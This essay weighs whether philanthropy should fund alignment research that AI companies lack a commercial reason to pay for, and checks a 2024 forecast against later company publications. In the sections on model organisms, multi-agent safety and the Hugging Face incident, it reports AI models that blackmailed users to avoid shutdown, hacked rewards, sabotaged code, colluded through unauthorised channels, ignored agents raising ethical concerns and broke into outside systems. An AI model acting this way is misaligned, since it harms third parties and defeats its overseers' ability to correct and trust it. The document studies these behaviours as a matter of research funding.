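# Objections to dividing alignment work between AI companies and philanthropy by private return

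## The proposal to divide alignment work by who profits from it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. AI companies, the firms that train frontier models (the most capable models at a given time, released or not), pay for a good deal of it. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Charitable foundations and some governments also pay for alignment research, mostly by outside researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The two groups of funders face overlapping lists of problems, and nobody divides the problems between them. One proposal is to divide them according to who profits from the work.

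A company can profit from research that makes its chatbot follow instructions. A customer who asks for two hundred words and gets six hundred will try a rival's product, so the company that fixes the fault earns back what it spent. But a theorem about supervising systems smarter than their supervisors may never make money. One example would be a proof that a weak judge who questions two powerful systems, each trying to expose the other's errors, will arrive at the truth under certain conditions. If such systems arrive and the conditions hold, the theorem could matter more than any product improvement. Even so, no customer today would notice whether anyone had proved it, and once it is published, every company can use it without paying the mathematician.

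### Private return and displacement

The private return on a piece of research is what a company itself gains from it, most obviously better products, but also a better reputation, easier hiring and easier compliance with the law. A public good benefits people who did not pay for it and is not used up when shared. The theorem is close to a pure public good. Private buyers pay for too little of such goods because each buyer weighs the cost against only its own share of the benefit.

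Much profitable research is also a public good. When a company publishes a better method for training a model to follow instructions, its rivals can read the paper. The company still does the work because its own gain covers the cost. The relevant question is therefore how large a project's private return is relative to its cost, regardless of whether other people also benefit.

Under the division rule, companies pay for alignment work with high private return and philanthropy pays for work with low private return. The reason has to do with displacement, the share of a grant that replaces money someone else would have spent on the same work. If the grant is G and displacement is d, then

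extra work = G × (1 − d)

A $10 million grant with displacement of 0.9 adds $1 million of work, while the same grant with displacement of 0.1 adds $9 million. The grantee spends $10 million in both cases. The difference depends on what another funder does with its own money, which the grantee's accounts don't show. Donors should therefore look for low displacement.

Donors should look for low displacement only when other things are equal, because the formula counts dollars of work and leaves out how much good the work does. In the example, the high-displacement grant would do as much good as the other if each dollar of the work it funded did nine times as much good. Displacement is also hard to measure, because it depends on what a company would have done without the donor, which nobody observes. The division rule therefore uses private return as a proxy and assumes that a company would have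 paid for work it stands to gain from. Much of the argument over the rule is about how good a proxy that is.

### The commercial equilibrium

The best case for the rule starts with how a company sets its safety budget. Suppose the company cares only about money. Safety research still earns something, because it protects the brand and prevents harms that bring lawsuits and regulation, but each additional dollar earns less than the one before. Research on capabilities, which makes models able to do more, earns money too. The company gains by moving money to whichever kind of research earns more from the last dollar spent, and it stops when the last dollar earns the same in both.

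Now suppose a donor pays an outside team to solve a safety problem that the company would have paid to solve. The team publishes its method and the company adopts it. This removes one of the company's more profitable safety problems, so the next dollar it spends on safety earns less than before, and less than a dollar spent on capabilities research. The company then moves money from safety to capabilities until the returns are equal again, which offsets most of the donor's contribution.

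How much it takes out depends on how quickly returns fall on each side. Let the return on the last safety dollar fall by a for every extra million spent on safety, and the return on the last capabilities dollar fall by b for every extra million spent there. Hold the company's total budget fixed and treat outside work as a perfect substitute for its own. After a grant of G million the company withdraws w million from safety. Total safety work has then risen by G − w and capabilities spending by w, and the returns are level again when

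a × (G − w) = b × w

which gives w = G × a / (a + b). Displacement, w divided by G, is a / (a + b). If the two returns fall equally fast, displacement is one half. But capabilities budgets are far larger than safety budgets, and another million dropped into a very large pot should hardly change what the next million earns, so b is probably small beside a. With a nine times b, displacement is 0.9, as in the grant that bought a tenth of what it paid for. As b approaches zero, displacement approaches one.

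The theorem is a different case. The company was spending nothing on it, so there is nothing to withdraw, and displacement by the company is zero. (Another donor might have paid, which is displacement of a more ordinary kind.)

In this model, companies spend the withdrawn money on capabilities. A donor who gives $10 million at displacement of 0.9 therefore adds $1 million to safety work and, in effect, $9 million to speeding up AI development, which is the opposite of what most such donors want. These amounts are small next to what companies already spend on capabilities, so this is more a reason to prefer other grants than to think commercially useful ones do harm.

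Money appears to move in roughly this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power, or compute, among capabilities research, safety research and serving paying customers. All three use the same chips, so a chip used for safety research cannot earn money elsewhere. Gan cites an Anthropic filing in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If outside research freed a chip from safety work, there would be immediate demand for it elsewhere.

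The argument describes a company that cares only about money, but some companies may spend more on safety than profit justifies because their leaders or staff worry about catastrophe. If such a company fixes its safety budget in advance, outside work that solves one problem frees its researchers for the next, so the donor's money still adds to safety research, though on a topic the donor did not choose. The quality of the work may also depend on who does it, since a researcher who worries about loss of control may refuse a patch that only hides a fault, while a purely commercial hire would ship it. The algebra holds only if a company can use outside work as readily as its own. These points do not justify the typical grant for commercially useful work, but they make displacement of exactly one unlikely.

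A related argument is based on public alarm instead of profit. Visible failures alarm companies and governments, which respond with safety spending and regulation. The failures then decrease and the alarm fades. Charitable money that prevents small visible failures therefore partly replaces the effort those failures would have provoked. This does not apply to long-range theory or to research on how countries could verify a treaty on AI, since neither changes how often today's systems fail in public. The argument leads to much the same list of things worth funding, but its reasoning is shakier because it relies on failures being bad enough to prompt action and mild enough to recover from, and because governments do not respond to accidents consistently.

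### OpenAI's line, which runs by access

OpenAI drew a similar line, on other grounds, in February 2026, when it announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research launched in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, assigns AI companies the research that depends on frontier models and a great deal of compute, which independent researchers often find difficult. It leaves much of the rest to others: "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage." A party has a comparative advantage in a kind of work when it gives up less other work to do it than another party would.

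OpenAI hardly mentions profit in dividing the work. It comes closest when it remarks that conceptual, theoretical and speculative ideas may not fit any one organisation's roadmap. It separates its own work from everyone else's mainly by model access, meaning what a researcher may do with a model, from sending it questions to retraining it or reading its internal states. OpenAI also gives a reason unrelated to profit or access, which is that today's dominant methods may fail to scale, and the field will then want foundational work that did not share their assumptions. The proposal warrants some caution, because reserving the study of frontier models for companies also reserves the study of OpenAI's own products for them.

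Profit and access often give the same answer. They come apart in two of the four possible cases.

| | Needs a frontier model | Does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| High private return | Making the newest chatbot follow instructions: a job for companies on either test | A cheaper filter for harmful requests, which a researcher can develop on a small model: companies by profit, but outsiders are able to do it |
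| Low private return | A fault that appears only in the newest models and does not yet cost any customer anything: philanthropy by profit, companies by access | The theorem about supervision: philanthropy and outside researchers on either test |

The lower left cell is the awkward one because the division rule makes philanthropy pay while the people who can do the work are at a company. The rule is about who pays for research, whereas OpenAI's statement is mostly about who does it. A company can pay for research done elsewhere, as OpenAI did with this grant, and a donor could in principle pay for research done inside a company.

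The grant is a decent test of the formula. OpenAI wrote that its money would let the current round fund more projects that had already been vetted, without creating a new programme or influencing which projects were selected. If that is right, displacement was low, because the extra projects had passed review and lacked only money. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

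But on a strict reading of the rule, a company should not make such a grant. The topics OpenAI lists for the fund include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, none of which will do much to increase subscriptions. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. A defender of the rule could answer that reputation is part of private return and that a few million pounds buys some. That is fair up to a point, but if private return is broadened until it covers whatever a company funds, the rule can no longer be used to predict what companies will fund.

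The funded projects are harder to sort than the theorem and the chatbot suggest. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. This looks like theory that a company could ignore. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The aim is to make training more predictable and so easier to steer towards safer results. But the UK AI Security Institute says the project will also test whether a change to the model's internal design speeds up training and improves performance. Any AI company would pay for that, so a single grant can produce both public and private returns.

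### What each side spends

Philanthropic funding for this field has grown very quickly. The American grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which puts August 2026 alone at $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. The totals cover more than alignment research, so they are an upper limit on what this one funder spends on alignment.

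Some of the largest grants fit the division rule. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will scale up rigorous alignment research. It also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and approved that grant twelve days after the first conversation. Other grants are harder to classify. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, but AI companies have an obvious use for the kind of research this nonprofit is known for, AI control (ways of keeping an AI system in check even if it is trying to misbehave). Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and salaries that can compete for top talent, and says its main constraint is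 its own staff time.

The Alignment Project is small by comparison. It began with a little over £15 million in July 2025 and reached £27 million in February 2026, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant, £27 million is about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, which is plenty for a mathematician who needs a salary and funding for two doctoral students.

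No comparable dollar total seems to have been published for the companies' side. The closest figure is the share of compute that one company uses for safety work. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Citing the company's post, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs.

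The 6% figure covers one week at one company and excludes salaries. It also depends on how the company separated safety projects from everything else, and Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research and can advance it. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to the alignment of superintelligent systems over four years, and a 2024 call by a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages have different bases, so they are not exactly comparable, but 6% is far below both.

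Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, against $433 million in 2023. His figures appear in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The 6% figure can't be applied to this total, because it is a share of research compute only and the total includes serving customers. But a single company that put 2.5% of a $40 billion compute bill into safety would spend $1 billion, matching everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

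Other attempts to measure the companies' effort are rougher. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) relies on a staffing estimate and concludes that investment in safety roles looks negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, measures the safety share of companies' research output, but its author calls the link between that measure and what really matters dubious. Companies also bear safety costs outside research. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Accepting such a large expense suggests that companies will spend heavily on safety measures they think they need.

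Donors can apply the division rule without the missing figure for a company's total safety budget. They need to know which problems the company leaves unfunded and whether it will continue to do so, which a 2024 study of the companies' published research had already tried to forecast. Companies with budgets of this size can outspend any foundation on research they want, but a few million dollars from a donor may be most of the money for a problem they ignore.

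There are three objections to using the rule as it is. First, which research is profitable changes with incentives, so a donor may fund a neglected problem and find, before the grant runs out, that companies would have paid for the work. Second, some neglected problems require a kind of model access that only the companies have, so donors cannot solve them just by funding outside researchers. Third, a donor's money may achieve more inside a company even where outsiders have the comparative advantage, because the company's researchers may get much more done per dollar.

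## A 2024 forecast of what companies would neglect, checked against events

The division rule requires someone to judge whether companies will profit from a piece of research before anyone does it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made that judgement for eleven kinds of safety research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They finished in September 2024, so their judgements can now be checked against about two years of company publications.

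The three authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wrote partly for funders, who might otherwise waste money on work that companies would do anyway. They studied "safe AI development", the technical work of building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of accident or misuse. This is broader than alignment research, but most of their categories belong to both.

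### How the study worked

The study covered 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The researchers looked for papers of the second kind by searching a preprint server for safety-related terms in titles. They put each paper in the single category that fitted it best.

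| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Forecast of company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of people's judgements in training | 31 (39%) | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 (24%) | No large fall |
| Robustness | Keep systems reliable on unusual inputs | 10 (13%) | No large fall |
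| Safety evaluations | Test systems for dangerous properties | 9 (11%) | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts by AI systems to gain power | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make systems report what they believe | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Find new kinds of AI that are safe by construction | 2 (3%) | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
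| Model organisms | Give a model a flaw on purpose in order to study it | 1 (1%) | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays neglected |
| Control | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Some growth |

Companies don't publish everything, so the forecast also relied on judgments of how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. These effects amount to private return, though the forecast doesn't use that term. Training on human feedback did well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful.

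Research on model organisms did badly on all three. Customers would not notice it, and news of a deliberately misaligned model might alarm them. Evidence that AI systems can deceive might bring new regulation, and a company would be easier to find negligent if there were proof it knew how its product could fail. The models studied are also simpler than the best ones, so the results would do little to improve products. On this reasoning the private return is negative, so neglect should be especially easy to predict.

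Some of the categories are very wide. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that human feedback, the most crowded category, includes both methods in everyday use and speculative ones such as debate, the method behind the theorem about a weak judge and two powerful systems. They expected companies to concentrate on the everyday methods, but a donor who looked only at the 39% would have concluded that companies were also covering work like that theorem.

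The authors called their predictions tentative, gave no probabilities and specified the period only as the next few years. They also hedged their two clearest forecasts of neglect, which concerned model organisms and multi-agent safety. Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms, so the authors thought the company might continue that work even against the general incentives. They expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built systems that act on their own, and Google DeepMind was already doing related work, but they thought it would remain hard to assign blame when several systems failed together. They expected companies to avoid slow, foundational research on safety by design, especially since nobody had a well-developed alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's models.

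### Model organisms

The forecast for model organisms proved wrong within a year, because Anthropic continued the work. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues there trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) cites that study and compares auditing techniques across models with various hidden behaviours.

Another Anthropic team, MacDiarmid and colleagues, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises their findings. Models that learned to reward hack began to misbehave more generally. Standard alignment training made them behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved in tasks where they acted on their own. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the team used training documents to break the association between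 reward hacking and being bad.

Anthropic's work fits the exception that Delaney and colleagues had made for it, but OpenAI's does not. Other researchers had discovered that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become misaligned in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reproduced this result with wrong answers in many different domains. The researchers also found a feature inside the models that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. A small amount of further training on harmless data also reversed the damage. OpenAI was also planning a new misalignment research team, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field.

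The forecast may have been right about Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists 14 of the company's safety outputs for 2025, and none of the titles suggests work on model organisms, but the list is only a selection.

By October 2026 researchers had begun to write about how to make model organisms well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work showing that what researchers find inside such a model depends strongly on how they trained it. Researchers outside the companies have also been active, since they can build many of these models from ones that anyone can download, as with the 33 in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

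A donor who relied on the forecast to make a two-year grant for model organisms in late 2024 would have seen at least two of the three companies publish on the subject before the grant ended. The grant could still have been useful, because the companies may have studied different questions, and OpenAI's paper shows that they sometimes take up a subject because someone else has found something interesting. But the donor could no longer have assumed that displacement was close to zero.

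### Multi-agent safety

Companies also moved into multi-agent safety. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in every task.

In one of them, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team built from the same model scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. In some runs, agents that ignored ethics also ignored emails from agents that raised concerns,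 or left those agents out of later conversations.

The result depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller gap between team and individual than Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues say that the vast majority of safety research has studied one agent at a time. So the neglect that the 2024 study described was real and lasted well after the forecast.

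Google DeepMind approached the subject more theoretically. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argued that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. They proposed confining such agents to simulated economies with market rules, reputations and oversight. In June 2026, the company and four partners offered up to $10 million to outside researchers working on multi-agent safety (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026).

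Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) followed in August. In one experiment, described in the trade press article *When AI Agents Clash*, the researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project. In the wider study, they warned of sabotage and escalation when agents share a digital space.

The forecast was wrong about the category as a whole, but it may still be right about part of it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the terms of the $10 million call, distinguishes teams of agents that work for one owner from agents that belong to different owners. A company that sells a team of agents has an obvious reason to make the team behave. It has less reason to study what happens when its agents meet a rival's, because neither company would clearly be to blame for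 the result, an obstacle that Delaney and colleagues had named.

The call concerns agents with different owners. Its organisers expect market forces to solve only some of the problems, and they assess each proposal for "philanthropic fit", meaning whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This applies the division rule to the selection of individual projects, which should work better than ruling whole categories in or out.

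### Safety by design and the forecasts of growth

Nobody can yet say whether the forecast for safety by design was right. Arb Research's lists of company work in 2025 include nothing that is obviously safety by design, but the lists are incomplete. The original count was also only two papers. One was *Discovering Agents*, in which Kenton and colleagues tried to define precisely what makes something an agent. Four of its six authors appear among the Google DeepMind safety researchers that Arb Research named three years later, so people who could write such papers were still there.

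Even if companies have stayed away from the category, not all of it is necessarily a good place for charitable money. Delaney and colleagues noted that the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into one branch, which aims at AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety. A donor to that branch would risk displacing government funding. They also reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of another branch, had moved away because it doubted that the work would produce results in time. Companies may neglect a subject because it is unprofitable or because it is unpromising, and a count of papers cannot distinguish between these reasons.

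The forecasts of growth have been more accurate. On honesty, Anthropic published tests of lie-detection techniques on a collection of dishonest models, and Google DeepMind researchers wrote about how hard it is to evaluate a deception detector. On power-seeking, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, with new cases that include models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. On unlearning, Anthropic described a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate parts of a model, which the company can then switch on or off. Companies have also taken up control research.

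These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because safety research overall has probably grown since 2024, and a forecast that a small category would grow somewhat was likely to come true for almost any category. The forecasts of neglect were harder to get right, and they are the ones a donor can use to decide where to give. Two of those three failed, at least for the category as a whole, and the third remains open.

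### Changed incentives and company values

The forecast was wrong partly because companies' incentives changed after 2024. Companies began to sell and use agents in large numbers, and groups of those agents caused problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three of the most prominent recent AI safety incidents as multi-agent in important ways. In one of them, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels and accessed other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. After that, it was much harder for companies to leave multi-agent safety to others.

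Another part came from what people at the companies care about. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left values out. They accepted that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but could not tell how that concern would translate into particular research topics, and thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. Both reasons are sensible, but the omission still mattered, because one company's preferences seem to have shaped the totals even in their own data. Anthropic wrote about two thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues wondered whether this reflected its history more than any general incentive.

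How many companies take up a subject, and when, is a rough guide to whether incentives or values explain the work. Incentives are more likely if several companies with different cultures start at about the same time, and values are more likely if one company works on it for years while the others do little. By this test, the growth of multi-agent safety work looks mostly like the result of a change in incentives. Work on model organisms looks more mixed, since Anthropic did it from the start and OpenAI began later.

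The difference matters to a donor because work that depends on the values of a company's staff can stop when the staff changes. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on supervising systems smarter than people, less than a year after announcing it. One of the team's two leaders continued similar work at Anthropic. A donor who had stayed out of that subject because OpenAI was covering it would have had to reconsider.

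The criteria also leave much to judgement. Commenting on a LessWrong post about the study, a reader called sanyer asked why control was not on the list of neglected subjects. The companies had published no papers on it, and the study's own analysis found that they had little to gain from it. Delaney and colleagues had listed it among the growing categories because they saw no particular reason for companies to avoid it and thought outside researchers might show that it worked. Control research did grow, so applying the criteria more strictly would have produced another failed forecast.

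The same reader questioned the argument that companies would avoid research on model organisms for fear of regulation. A company might expect that a misaligned model will be difficult to produce even on purpose. Publishing such a result would suggest that alignment is fairly easy and regulation less necessary, so the company would have a reason to do the research. Whether a company has an incentive to do or avoid the research then depends on what it expects to find, which an outsider is poorly placed to know.

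### The trouble with counting papers

The 2024 totals were also less reliable than the percentages suggest. A bug in the authors' code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which summarizes that version, gives 61 papers and three empty categories. The correction raised the total to 80 and left two categories empty. The list of neglected subjects stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

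The corrected version also had gaps. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), the LessWrong post about the study, and estimated that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output from the period. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts of comparable standard and two further papers that would count under a broader definition. Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of the papers because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website did not link to them. He declined to add them because correcting the list for only one company would have made it inconsistent.

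Adding the three papers would raise interpretability from 24% of the total to 27% and leave the order of the categories unchanged. But missing papers matters far more at the bottom of the table, which is the part donors look at. One missed paper there would have doubled the count for model organisms.

There were signs of undercounting there. Google DeepMind had built a set of tests for cooperation among agents, called Melting Pot, and had a whole team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. The count for multi-agent safety was still zero, partly because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms, as the authors acknowledged. They also discussed an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, placing it under the power-seeking category while noting that it overlapped with model organisms. Because each paper was assigned only one category,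 work that fit two was counted in only one of them.

Another problem is deciding what counts as a paper. Delaney and colleagues included some short Anthropic updates because Anthropic's website called them papers, but excluded comparable Google DeepMind blog posts. Companies now publish a lot of research in other forms. OpenAI runs a blog of informal alignment updates, and Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work is in its system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Companies may not publish robustness research at all, since publishing a defence helps attackers get around it.

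It is also unclear which organisation should get credit for a paper. The 2026 study of misbehaving agents lists Aengus Lynch as first author. He is at a company called Theorem and did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Under the 2024 rules, the study would count as Anthropic's because it is on Anthropic's website, but it would not if the same people had published it elsewhere.

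Even a perfect count of papers would not measure their quality. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score each paper in the *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, but gave up, largely because scorers would be hard to find. The list's description calls the spreadsheet unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, first author on the paper that the study used for its account of control, rejected paper counts as a way of comparing companies with everyone else. Greenblatt judged, without measuring it, that outside research had probably produced more safety progress in total.

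### A larger count with different gaps

A larger sample does not settle the matter, because the gaps depend on how the papers are categorized. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It covers five companies (the original three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A language model sorted the papers into eight categories. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

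Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. This broadly agrees with the 2024 study by Delaney and colleagues, but the two findings aren't fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of the earlier data on Anthropic and OpenAI. They also looked for research on what happens after release, which the 2024 study had left out. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 versus 8).

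None of these gaps is on the 2024 list. Some, such as copyright, have little to do with alignment, but others are relevant to it. An AI system that keeps lonely teenagers talking for hours may be doing what its developer wants but not what its users would want on reflection. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. They argue that companies have reasons to underplay such harms, since research into them could hurt sales or help people who sue. If so, the private return on this research is negative for a more lasting reason than it was for model organisms, because the harm comes from something the company earns money from.

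Strauss and colleagues also include values in their explanation, but they think concern about catastrophe draws companies towards speculative dangers and away from harms already happening, instead of adding to useful safety research.

Their data also show that a large count can miss a major paper. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the best known in the field, seems to be absent except for an earlier version with no citations. The paper has about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers they counted have 17,709 in total.

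### Why evaluations are an exception

Delaney and colleagues warned that their study alone could not identify good grants. They did not assess how promising each line of research was, whether it might do harm or bring other benefits, or which institutions were best placed to carry it out.

Delaney and colleagues also made an exception for safety evaluations, which they thought governments and philanthropists might usefully support however much companies were already doing. Taken literally, the division rule would leave evaluations to companies, which have strong incentives to work on them because regulators increasingly ask for them and a good result can improve a company's reputation. But a company also gains from a test that its models are sure to pass, and it may prefer to develop the tests itself so that it can shape them. Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves the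 problem, because a firm known for easy tests may get more business, as has happened with some financial auditors.

The exception makes sense in terms of displacement. A company learns about its model from its own evaluations, but others need an independent evaluation to judge whether to believe the company, and the company cannot supply that itself. If a donor pays for an independent check, the company will not cancel many of its own tests in response, so displacement can be low even though the private return on evaluations in general is high.

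This applies only to grants that pay for independence. If a donor pays for a set of tests, and companies then run the tests on their own models and report the results, the donor has mostly saved the companies the cost of writing the tests.

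## How research becomes profitable, or stops being so, during a grant

Within about two years, companies took up two of the three subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected them to neglect. Research grants often run for three years, so a donor can choose a subject correctly by the division rule and still spend part of the money on work that companies have begun to pay for. How much this matters depends on what makes the private return change, how often it changes, and how much of a grant is lost when it does.

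### Human feedback becomes a product

Training on human feedback began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody knew how to write down as a formula. They tested a method on video games and simulated robots in their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two short clips of a robot moving and picked the one closer to what they wanted. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised to get a high score from it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips.

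There was no market for this work, and OpenAI was still a nonprofit. The method became commercially valuable when OpenAI applied it to language models. Without such training, a language model continues a piece of text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. The company could now please customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size, which cost less to run. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, came out that November, and other AI companies soon sold similar chatbots.

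The change took five years, but most of it came in the last one. A three-year grant for this research that began in 2017 would have ended well before ChatGPT appeared. One that began in 2021 would have been in its second year when ChatGPT came out and AI companies suddenly started hiring for the same work. The date would have been hard to predict from the research itself, because the basic method had changed little, while language models had become good enough to be worth training this way.

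### Investors arrive in interpretability

Interpretability seemed further from any market, because customers judge a model by its answers and rarely ask what goes on inside it. But in April 2025 Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, less than a year after its founding (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The second round was nearly as large as Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution.

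By November, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

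The division rule mentions only companies and philanthropy, but a grant can also displace investors' money. A donor who pays for an interpretability tool that Goodfire would have built for its customers has added little. Still, a valuation reflects expected future sales, and it doesn't show how much research the money will fund or how much of that research anyone will publish. Goodfire has to build things customers want, such as Ember, the platform it was developing with them in 2025. It has less reason to fund a careful study showing that a popular method doesn't work, which a donor could still support.

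Researchers are harder to divide between companies and charities than research questions are. A startup with $150 million can hire the same few researchers a charity hopes to support, so the charity may have to pay more even for work on questions no investor cares about.

### A break-in raises the cost of failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers, but the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes four behaviours that contributed. The agents cheated to get better scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had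 ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Many of the agents had found the answer days before the attack but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they got it.

Researchers already knew about problems of this kind. Unauthorised communication and goals adopted from other agents belong to multi-agent safety, which companies had little reason to study in 2024. Before July, neglecting these problems had done OpenAI little harm that outsiders could see.

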